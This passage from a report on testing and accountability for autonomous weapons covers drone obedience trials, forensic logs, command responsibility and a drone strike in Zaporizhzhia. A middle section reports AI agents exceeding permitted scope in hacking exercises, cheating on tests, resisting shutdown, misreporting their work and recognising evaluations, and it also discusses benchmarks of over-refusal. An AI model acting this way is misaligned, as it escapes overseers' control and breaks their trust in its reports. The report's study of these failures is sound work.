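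| Stop command, jammed radio | Repeat the command every second while a jammer blocks 90 per cent of messages | 99 per cent of drones stop within a minute, and the rest when their permission expires |
| Expired authorisation | Withhold 3,000 renewals | No drone begins an attack after the expiry time |
| Conflicting orders | Stage 300 conflicts, such as a court's ban and a commander's claim that a higher court has lifted it | No attack until the right key-holder settles the conflict |
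| Forged orders | Mix 10,000 altered, repeated or wrongly signed orders with genuine ones | The system rejects every forgery and accepts every genuine order |
| Plainly unlawful orders | Give 3,000 orders to attack hospitals, crowds or a legislature | The system carries out none |
| Lawful orders | Give 3,000 ordinary orders, mixed with the unlawful ones | The system refuses no more than 20 |

In the jamming test, a drone has about a 0.2 per cent chance (0.9^60) of missing every command for a minute, so the 99 per cent criterion leaves some room for drones behind hills. But jammers can block a link for minutes at a time, so the testers need a real jammer, not just a program that drops messages at random. For the expiry test, they should also restart some drones in flight and feed others a false time.

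The conflict test should include cases in which nobody answers or the only reply is automatic. Testers should vary the wording of the unlawful orders, use military jargon, and split some orders into steps that each look harmless. They should write these orders after the developer has frozen the software, so that nobody can train the system on them.

The lawful orders in the test should include some that resemble unlawful ones, such as an order to attack an ammunition store 400 metres from a hospital. Otherwise, a system that refuses every attack near a hospital would seem better at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones than it is.

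### Wrongful obedience and wrongful refusal

Wrongful obedience means carrying out an order that the system should have refused, and wrongful refusal means rejecting a lawful one. Testers who counted only wrongful obedience would give a perfect score to a useless drone that never takes off, and if they counted only wrongful refusal, a dangerous drone that obeys everybody would get the same score.

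A combined score can also mislead. If 99 of every 100 test orders are lawful, a system that obeys all of them scores 99 per cent, even though it would obey an order to attack parliament. Testers should therefore report the two error rates separately and set a limit for each.

The limits can differ because the errors do different amounts of harm. The table allows no unlawful attacks but up to 20 wrongful refusals in 3,000 lawful orders. With 20 refusals, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of wrongful refusal is below 1 per cent. A stop command is also a lawful order, but ignoring one is much more dangerous than declining to attack a fuel depot, so testers need to count ignored stop commands separately and allow none.

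### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Passing every trial doesn't prove that a system never fails. If it fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small failure rates, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

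If overseers send 10,000 stop commands a year, counting each drone separately, that bound still allows ten failures. To bring it down to one failure a year, testers would need 30,000 clean trials. Any failures during the test raise the bound quickly:

| Failures in 3,000 trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 10,000 commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
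| 1 | 1 in 630 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 | 26 |

A good system can fail the test by bad luck. One that ignores only one command in 10,000 has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. The manufacturer will then want to test again, which is reasonable if it has found and fixed a fault, but not if it just repeats the test until the system passes. A drone that ignores one command in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. The testers should log every attempt and show the whole log to those who approve the weapon.

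These trials are fairly cheap. If each takes five minutes and 30 drones fly at once, 3,000 trials take a little over eight hours.

### The same fault in every drone

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but 1,000 drones with the same software share its faults, so sending ten stop orders to all of them doesn't give 10,000 independent trials. If drones fail independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000, each order leaves about one drone still attacking. If a shared fault makes them all fail together at the same rate, then on average 999 orders in 1,000 stop every drone and one stops none. The average number of failures is the same, but an army can shoot down one stray drone more easily than 1,000.

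Shared faults also make a test less informative than it looks. Testers could reach 3,000 trials by sending three stop orders to 1,000 drones on one sunny afternoon. For a fault that affects all the drones at once, that is only three trials, and three clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. A better test would use fewer drones and vary the weather, terrain, jamming, battery charge, and time since the last restart. Shared faults are another reason to lock the warhead with a separate circuit.

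### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on parts of this list. None of these experiments used a fielded weapon, and no published obedience test of such a weapon has turned up.

In 2025 Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight leading models 322 requests for help in violating IHL, including advice on targeting civilians. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework*, most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused more than 98 per cent. These results are encouraging for chatbots, but a model that refused 98 per cent would still have helped with about six requests. Even if a model had refused all 322, testers could conclude only that its failure rate was probably below 1 in 107.

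*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on just over 500 questions about military law and rules of engagement. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, but the refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. *ARMOR 2025* treats refusal as a separate kind of failure because it leaves commanders without answers they need.

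*WARBENCH* (2026) found more refusals when it tested models on 136 military scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3 per cent of them, Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 per cent and the open model Qwen3.5 2.9 per cent. Models that refused more often did not reliably follow the law better when they did respond. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although these were as violent as the others, so the refusals seem to have depended partly on place names. Large models sometimes misjudged proportionality, while small ones designed to run on portable hardware made more basic legal errors. This is a problem for drones, which have little room for a large computer.

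In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) studied 31 public and three military models and concluded that today's models refuse many legitimate military questions, particularly about violence, terrorism and weapons. They want closed military models to reach zero refusals. That would be a good result on a test of only lawful requests, but a model that never refused anything would completely fail a test of whether it refuses unlawful orders.

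The refusal rates differ so much between studies that a model's general score is of little use to an army. The army's testers should use the orders its own commanders give, in the places where it expects to fight.

Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models resist being interrupted. They gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of their results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Both conclusions can be true, but an army that buys a single model for its whole force needs to know whether that particular model resists shutdown.

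### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, also provide indirect evidence. On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether OpenAI's models stayed within the permitted scope of simulated cybersecurity exercises. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The testers had switched off safeguards that normally block such activity, and the models could not reach any real system.

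Clear instructions greatly reduced violations. In AISI's first results, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when nobody had said whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions excluded it more explicitly, that fell to two in 500. A commander should therefore write out a mission's limits even if they seem obvious. At that rate, though, a force that issues 50 authorisations a day would still see one violation every five days, and with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 1 in 80.

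Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automatic. A weapon that halts to ask for permission would be no safer than an obedient one if it treated any reply as approval.

In difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI planted targets that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. AISI's test also measured whether a model stays within its limits, but there Astra did worse than its predecessor, so an army that relied on a single test could pick the wrong system.

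Some agents have also exceeded their limits outside simulations. AISI ran an exercise 122 times with several models, and its later investigation found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A month earlier, the institute had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

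In September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, still finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work through obstacles. Military developers will face the same difficulty, because an army wants drones that keep going despite smoke and jamming but stop at once when a judge tells them to.

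### Why targeting software may behave differently

The experiments with language-model agents probably exaggerate the risk that a simple drone would disobey in a way that looks deliberate. The program that recognises tanks in such a drone's camera images assigns a label to each image. It doesn't plan, and it can't ask for permission or look for a way around a ban. A broken receiver could keep the drone from responding to a stop command, but the drone would hardly override the command in order to finish its task.

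Written tests miss the system's most likely failures. A language model that knows the law on ambulances may answer every written question correctly without showing whether a camera can recognise an ambulance covered in mud. To test the drones, testers need pictures and test flights more than written orders.

The experiments are more relevant to coordinating systems, because the orchestrator and the targeting network that the Pentagon has announced may well contain language models that plan and use tools. The comparison is still loose, because the agents in the hacking exercises could choose from many actions, whereas a well-designed coordinator can only send tasks to drones, which check them against their own limits.

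### When a system recognises the test

A language model may behave better during a test, as soldiers do during an inspection. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at its highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's exercises, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour elsewhere, because the model so often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

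The problem may be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

A model that classifies its situation as a likely test may also behave worse than it would in reality, because nobody can get hurt in a test. AISI could not tell how far this explained Astra's attacks. OpenAI's system card reports that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their limits. A weapon that misclassified a war as an exercise could kill people while behaving exactly as it had in training.

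Testers can make a test harder for the system to recognise by running it during ordinary flights, with real radios and real terrain, and by giving the software no indication of whether the warhead is live. An army could also send unannounced stop commands during routine peacetime patrols. Neither method would expose a secret loyalty, so auditors would still have to search the training data and code.

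### Conditions nobody tried

Even a system that can't recognise a test may meet conditions that the testers didn't imagine. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours without a restart. A small rounding error had built up until the battery's clock was about a third of a second out, so it looked for an incoming Iraqi missile in the wrong place and did not fire. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors later found that nobody had expected the system to run for so long.

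Five-minute trials would never have revealed that error, even if the Army had run 3,000 of them. Every acceptance test should therefore run some drones for much longer than any planned mission, and the army should forbid use beyond the longest period tested. Enemy tricks are harder to anticipate, but a separate team paid a bonus for every failure it provokes would probably discover more of these tricks than the engineers who built the drone.

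### When to test again

Like a legal review, a test result applies only to the version examined, but some changes require repeating only part of the test:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained coordinating model, or new standing instructions for it | Conflicting, unlawful and lawful orders |
| New radio, antenna or receiver software | Stop commands, expired authorisations and forged orders |
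| New key-holders, or new rules on who can overrule whom | Stop commands, conflicting orders and forged orders |
| New target types or a new kind of terrain | Unlawful and lawful orders, and stop commands under jamming |
| New enemy jamming or deception | Stop commands under jamming, expired authorisations and forged orders |
| An ignored stop command or an unlawful attack in service | All of them |

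Developers may be wrong about which parts a change affects, so every update should also go through a short version of the whole test. Running 300 trials of each kind would take an afternoon and, if none failed, would be evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. That evidence is too weak to approve a new weapon, but the trials would catch an update that had broken the stop command outright.

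The army should also keep a fixed set of lawful and unlawful orders and give them to the coordinating system in a simulator every week. If the system refused 1 per cent of the lawful orders in March and refuses 4 per cent in June, something has changed, even if nobody knows of an update. The army should then send the system back to the testers before using it on another mission.

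## Investigating an attack and assigning responsibility

Even a force that has passed every test will sometimes attack the wrong target, and investigators then have to find out why. When soldiers shoot civilians, investigators can question the soldiers and everyone who heard the order. An attack drone usually destroys itself in the attack, and nobody may have been watching its video. Investigators therefore depend on records, most of which are controlled by the army that made the attack.

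### What investigators need to know

Suppose a drone hits a bus at 14:07 and kills 11 people. A commander may have ordered the attack, or authorised too large an area. The software may confuse buses with troop carriers, or a stop command may not have arrived. Investigators need different records to test each explanation:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Orders and mission authorisation, with signatures | Who chose the area, times and target types, and what they knew about civilians there |
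| Software version and its test results | Whether reviewers had approved this version, and whether anyone knew that it confused buses with troop carriers |
| Camera images and other sensor data | What the drone could have detected in its last minute |
| The software's labels and confidence scores | Why it picked the bus |
| Messages between the drone and the coordinating system | Whether the coordinator assigned the bus or the drone found it alone |
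| Stop commands, renewals and replies | Who tried to stop the drone, when, and whether it received the command |

The clocks used to timestamp the logs have to agree. If an officer sent a stop command 10 seconds before an explosion but the drone's clock was 20 seconds slow, the drone's log would place the explosion 10 seconds before the command. The coordinating system should therefore compare the clocks regularly and record any difference.

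An army could not fully investigate 24,000 attacks a day, but it could keep records of them all and open a case after a report of civilian harm, an ignored stop command or an attack outside the authorised limits. If one attack in 1,000 led to a case, there would be 24 new cases a day. If each case took one investigator two weeks, the army would need more than 300 investigators.

### Records that survive the explosion

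The authorisation, the software version and the list of keys can stay at the base. The drone can transmit the rest before it dives, in a short record of its position, the target's label and the number of its current permission. At 300 bytes each, the records of 24,000 attacks a day would take up about seven megabytes. Adding a 50-kilobyte image to each would bring the daily total to about 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

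Jamming can block these transmissions, so the drone should also pass a copy to a neighbouring drone that will fly home, and keep one on a chip in a steel capsule. Suppose the radio works half the time, the neighbour brings its copy back 60 per cent of the time, and investigators recover a readable chip after one attack in five. If these chances are independent, all three copies are lost in 16 per cent of attacks (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). The true share is probably higher, because a jammer may block transmissions to both the base and the neighbour.

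Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. A state could give its army less reason to lose records by agreeing that a missing log counts against the army in a claim for compensation. The same rule would be unfair in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove guilt.

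### Detecting altered logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even a single pixel in an image produces a different string. Each log entry can contain the hash of the previous entry. If someone deletes the entry that records a stop command, the hash stored in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it.

Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, each drone could send its newest hash once a minute to an outside body, such as the independent legal panel. A hash takes 32 bytes, so 1,000 drones would send about 46 megabytes a day, and the panel would learn nothing about the operation from the hashes. If the army later produced a log that did not match them, the panel would know that somebody had changed it.

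Checking a log against its hashes cannot expose false information that was in the log from the beginning. If a president's staff label a hotel full of legislators as an insurgent headquarters, the log will preserve the false label, along with the name of the account that entered it. A jammed drone also can't send its hashes, so someone could alter its log before contact returns. Investigators can compare that log with those of nearby drones. Suppose a drone hits a bus and its log has a ten-minute gap. If the 29 other drones nearby have complete records for the same ten minutes, jamming is a less likely explanation.

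Independent investigators would still need access. Additional Protocol I provides for a standing international fact-finding commission, but states must accept its authority, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for international rules on reporting incidents and on who may investigate them.

### Command responsibility

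Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that:

- forces committed a crime that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try
- the accused was their military commander, or effectively acted as one, and had effective control over them
- the accused knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crime or about to
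- the accused could have taken necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, stop it or report it for prosecution, but did not take all of them
- the crime resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly

Effective control depends on what a person can do in practice. A presidential aide with no military rank might have it if they can log into the coordinating system, and a general who can no longer log in might lack it.

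A commander who received a test report on the confusion between buses and troop carriers probably should have known about the problem, even if they never opened the report. Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, have more protection. Under the ICC's rule, quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they can be held responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A minister who never saw the report might therefore avoid liability in a case where a general would not.

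Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes that courts and scholars have doubted whether a superior's failure must have caused the crime, although the Statute requires the crime to be "a result" of that failure. Failing to punish anyone for the first bus attack cannot have caused that attack, but it may have contributed to the second.

Many national courts would apply a different rule. In a guide, the Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 of the International Criminal Court's then 123 member states that had adopted all or many of the Article 28(a) requirements for military commanders. At least 50 others had various provisions for punishing commanders. The United States, Russia and China are not members.

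### What a remote commander has to do

The leading case on "necessary and reasonable measures" concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who sent his militia to the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 to defend its president. According to the International Criminal Court's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018), the trial judges found that his troops had murdered, raped and pillaged there over nearly five months, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

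Bemba responded to the crimes by warning his troops in a speech, setting up inquiries and having several soldiers tried for looting. The trial judges considered these measures inadequate. In June 2018 the International Criminal Court (2018) reversed his conviction on appeal, with Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissenting. The three judges in the majority held that a commander need take only feasible and proportionate measures, not every conceivable one. They also found that the trial judges had not fully appreciated how hard it was for a commander in another country to investigate his troops.

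An essay in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* criticises the majority for setting a low standard when the Statute requires "all" necessary measures. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* argues that general distinctions based on location could help distant commanders shirk their duties. It adds that the trial judges had considered Bemba's distance from his troops, so the majority was actually objecting to how much weight they gave it.

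Most drone commanders will be far from the fighting. But a commander who receives the drones' logs and can stop them within two seconds doesn't face the difficulties Bemba did, because no foreign government has to cooperate. Distance would be a much stronger defence for a commander whose drones were jammed. In that case, a court should ask whether the commander expected the jamming and launched anyway.

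The appeal judges also limited when a poor inquiry counts against a commander. The inquiry's flaws must be serious, and the commander must have known of them and had the practical ability and authority to correct them. If investigators in a drone commander's inquiry into the bus read the coordinator's messages but ignore the camera images, all of these conditions could be met, because the commander could easily order someone to look at the images.

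### A crime without a criminal

Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds commanders responsible for crimes committed by their forces, so it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone cannot intend anything, so if it hits a bus because of a software error, there may be no crime for its commander to answer for. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that command responsibility would never apply to fully autonomous weapons. It adds that punishing the robot afterwards would make no sense.

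The conclusion is too sweeping, because people program, load and launch the weapons. A lieutenant who deliberately sends a drone to bomb a hospital has committed a crime, and a colonel who knew and did nothing can be responsible for it. The objection holds when everyone in the chain acted lawfully and only the machine went wrong.

A legislature could close that gap by making commanders liable for failing to prevent an attack that would have been a crime if a soldier had made it deliberately. National law is the easier place to start, because amending Article 28 of the ICC's statute would require ratification by seven-eighths of the court's members.

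### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Prosecutors can also charge the person who launched the drone, or ordered the launch, as a direct perpetrator. They then don't have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, just as they wouldn't if the person had fired a shell. They must still prove that the person had the state of mind the crime requires (the mental element).

Article 30 of the Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they want it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The drone's updated software, for example, would mistake a civilian vehicle for an armoured one about once in every four missions over a town. A commander who launches the drone to burn refuse lorries intends to destroy them. A commander who has read the test results and launches it against tanks, hoping it will not make that mistake, is reckless, and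 ICC judges have generally held that recklessness is not enough. A commander who never read the results is at most negligent.

If that commander launches 100 missions, the drone will misidentify about 25 civilian vehicles on average, and the chance of it misidentifying none is about one in 70 billion. The commander knows that the campaign will hit civilians but doesn't know whether any given mission will. Courts usually judge each attack separately, which would favour a commander who splits a campaign into 100 small authorisations. They should judge the campaign as a whole when one person approved all of it with the same error rate in mind.

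Other courts have accepted less than intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessly attacking civilians could count as doing so wilfully. Oddly, under the ICC's rules a general can be guilty because he should have known about a lieutenant's crime, but may escape punishment for recklessly launching an autonomous weapon. A state could make it an offence to launch such a weapon outside the conditions its reviewers approved, whether or not anyone dies.

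Operators also need some protection from blame. A supervisor who has five seconds to review each of 670 proposed targets an hour will eventually approve an attack on a bus. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Investigators should ask who set the pace before they ask why the supervisor failed to notice the bus.

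### Suing the developer

Prosecutors could charge a developer who built a weapon specifically to kill civilians, but an engineer who made an honest mistake has committed no war crime. The victims would have to sue, which would take money, experts and a court willing to hear them. Human Rights Watch points out that the deaths alone would not prove a defect, because a weapon can kill civilians while working as designed.

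American law adds immunities for the armed forces and their contractors. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

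The last condition could be useful against developers of autonomous weapons, because a company that hid failed tests could lose this defence. A complete log of test attempts would therefore help victims as well as reviewers. However, Human Rights Watch notes that contractors are also immune from civil claims over acts committed in wartime, and this immunity applies even if they hid failed tests.

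### What a state owes

International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, generally regardless of which officer was at fault. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the protocol's rules must pay compensation if the case demands it. To hold a state responsible for a drone attack, it would be enough to show that the drone belonged to its army and that the attack broke the law. No one would have to prove what the machine or any particular person intended, unless the rule in question requires proof of intent.

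An attack can kill civilians without breaking the law, for example when the commander took every feasible precaution but was mistaken, and the state then usually owes the victims nothing. Even when an attack is unlawful, victims seldom have a court where they can sue. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity from such lawsuits, even over Nazi war crimes. Ukraine's Supreme Court has allowed lawsuits against Russia since April 2022, but a Ukrainian family that wins one will struggle to collect the money.

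### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that it then chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. He relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team.

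The evidence varies in strength:

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in two largely intact drones | Times reporters photographed them, and Nvidia confirmed the model | What the drone that killed the three people carried |
| No antennas | Ukrainian investigators | Whether the drones chose targets or flew to fixed coordinates |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian air defence officers | The same |
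| Unencrypted terrain images, and code listing types of target | Ukrainian officials | Whether the code chose a target on 6 July |
| Propane tanks as the target | Ukrainian officials and experts, by inference | Where the drone was aiming when it hit the wall |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the Times did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The forensic team said it had examined that wreckage, but the team works for one side in the war, and no independent expert has published an analysis of the code.

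A missing antenna does not prove that a drone could select its own target. Kramer explains that some older drones fly to coordinates programmed in advance, and that pilots steer others through a fibre-optic cable. Neither kind needs to transmit by radio. A minicomputer is not proof either, because it might only compare the camera's view with stored images to keep the drone on course. The code is the best evidence of whether the drone could select a target, so an outside expert should examine it first.

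The conclusion is still plausible. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analyses which found that another Russian drone, the V2U, also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it and appeared to select its own targets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Russia is understood to have begun AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May, after months of similar tests with the V2U.

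Even if every Ukrainian claim is true, the drone may not be fully autonomous under the American definition. A person chose the petrol station, and the tanks at that one station could count as a "specific target group". The deaths may also have had little to do with the choice of target, because the drone crashed into an apartment building on the way.

Ukraine could read the code only because the Russians had left it unencrypted. An army that followed good security practice would encrypt it, denying the victims' investigators that evidence. A compromise, which few armies at war would accept, would be to encrypt the logs but give part of the key to an international body, so that it could help unlock them after an attack on civilians.

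### Who could answer for the three deaths

The first legal question is whether the petrol station was a military objective. If it was an ordinary civilian station, deliberately attacking it is a war crime. Kramer reports that, according to local air defence officials, Russia has aimed at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres during these trials. If the station supplied the Ukrainian army, it could have been a lawful target, and prosecutors would have to show that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

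To convict the programmer, prosecutors would have to prove that the programmer knew of a plan to attack civilian sites and helped with it. Code that recognises propane tanks would not be enough, because military bases have them too. Training images taken from ordinary petrol stations would support the charge, as would messages about the trials in the city.

The person who launched the drone may have loaded the route or only received a sealed file with coordinates. Prosecutors would have to show that this person knew the destination was a civilian petrol station. They would not have to show that anyone wanted to kill Bubynets, since the crime is directing an attack at a civilian object.

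The strongest evidence against the commander would be an order naming the station. Without one, prosecutors could use command responsibility if they could prove that the person who launched the weapon, or another subordinate, committed a crime. A record of similar strikes since May would help show that the commander knew or should have known. The ICC can pursue people far from the launch site. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over missile strikes on Ukraine's power system, though none of them is in custody.

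The case against Russia as a state would need the least proof about individuals. Ukraine would have to show that the drone was Russian and the attack unlawful. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022, so the family cannot bring a case over this attack to the court in Strasbourg. The family may be able to submit a claim to the Register of Damage that the Council of Europe set up for Ukraine in 2023. More than 30 states signed a convention in December 2025 to create a commission that would decide such claims, but the source of the money remains unsettled.

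Nvidia is a less promising defendant. It told the Times that it sells the minicomputer to students, developers and startups, but not in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. Prosecutors or claimants would have to show that Nvidia knew where particular units were going. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* quotes a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, which suggests the resellers would be easier to pursue.

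### The reported test near Bakhmut

The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account. The drones had no connection to anyone and sent no video. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and reportedly found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

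Small Wars Journal places the test around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Nobody has published the exact date, the unit, any wreckage or the names of the dead. Kokhanovskyy may be telling the truth, and admitting to a test that broke his own country's rules gives him some credibility, but he has a commercial interest in making the drones seem impressive.

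A prosecutor would need both physical evidence of an attack and evidence of how the weapons were ordered or used. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators have bodies, debris and a date but no access to the orders. Near Bakhmut, a man who claims to know how the drones were used has described them, but there is no physical evidence to check his account against.

The attack near Bakhmut may also have been lawful, since soldiers are legitimate targets. An investigator would want to know whether any of the dead were already wounded or surrendering when they were attacked, but a later flight over the area could hardly show this. Several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in spring 2024, so the limits of the search area matter too. Kokhanovskyy said everything the drones saw would be killed. If civilians were inside the area, that remark could help prove that whoever approved the test knew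 the risk.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, and then it would be unfair to blame either of them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, and the commander did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, because in a just war somebody must be responsible for each death.

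Human Rights Watch used this as a legal argument for a ban. It said that commanders would often lack the technical knowledge to foresee an unlawful attack, and might be unable to stop one that happened too fast or after communications had failed. It considers civil damages a poor substitute for a criminal conviction because they carry less condemnation.

The law-of-war specialist Michael Schmitt has defended the view that existing law already covers anyone who deploys an unpredictable weapon. A commander who releases a drone over a town without knowing whether it can recognise buses can be held responsible for that decision, even if the drone selected a bus as its target. This answers Sparrow well when the commander knew the weapon was unreliable, but not when a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody foresaw.

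Attacks carried out by humans can also kill civilians without anyone being held responsible. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul mistook an aid worker for a terrorist and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Automation could make such cases much more common. If a force made 24,000 attacks a day, and one in every 10,000 involved a fatal mistake for which nobody was to blame, there would be nearly 900 such mistakes a year.

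The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove fault. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. A family would have to show whose drone it was and what it destroyed, but not why the software chose the target. The scheme would mainly help victims, and sooner than a trial could. It would do less to deter a rich state. If a state paid $100,000 for each of 900 deaths in a year, it would owe $90 million, which a large army could treat as a running cost.

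Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The officer who signs a mission authorisation already comes close to doing this. Someone who had to answer personally for about 25 mistakes in 100 town missions would want to see the test results and might well refuse to sign. But imprisoning an officer for something nobody could have foreseen would be unjust, even if the officer had signed. Losing a command or a pension would be more suitable.

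In November 2026, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, made a broader proposal in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He calls for a treaty that places enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable. He argues that once the enemy jams a drone, liability can depend only on what people did before launch, and those people never saw the target. A commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while jammed is unlikely to face prosecution.

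He uses Zaporizhzhia as his example and asks who intended the deaths, since the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim. The example is weak because the operators reportedly chose a particular petrol station, and existing law covers deliberate attacks on civilian sites. His argument fits a drone searching a large area for tanks much better. Company liability would also give developers a reason to test more carefully, but only in countries whose courts have jurisdiction over them.

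| Reply | What it provides | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
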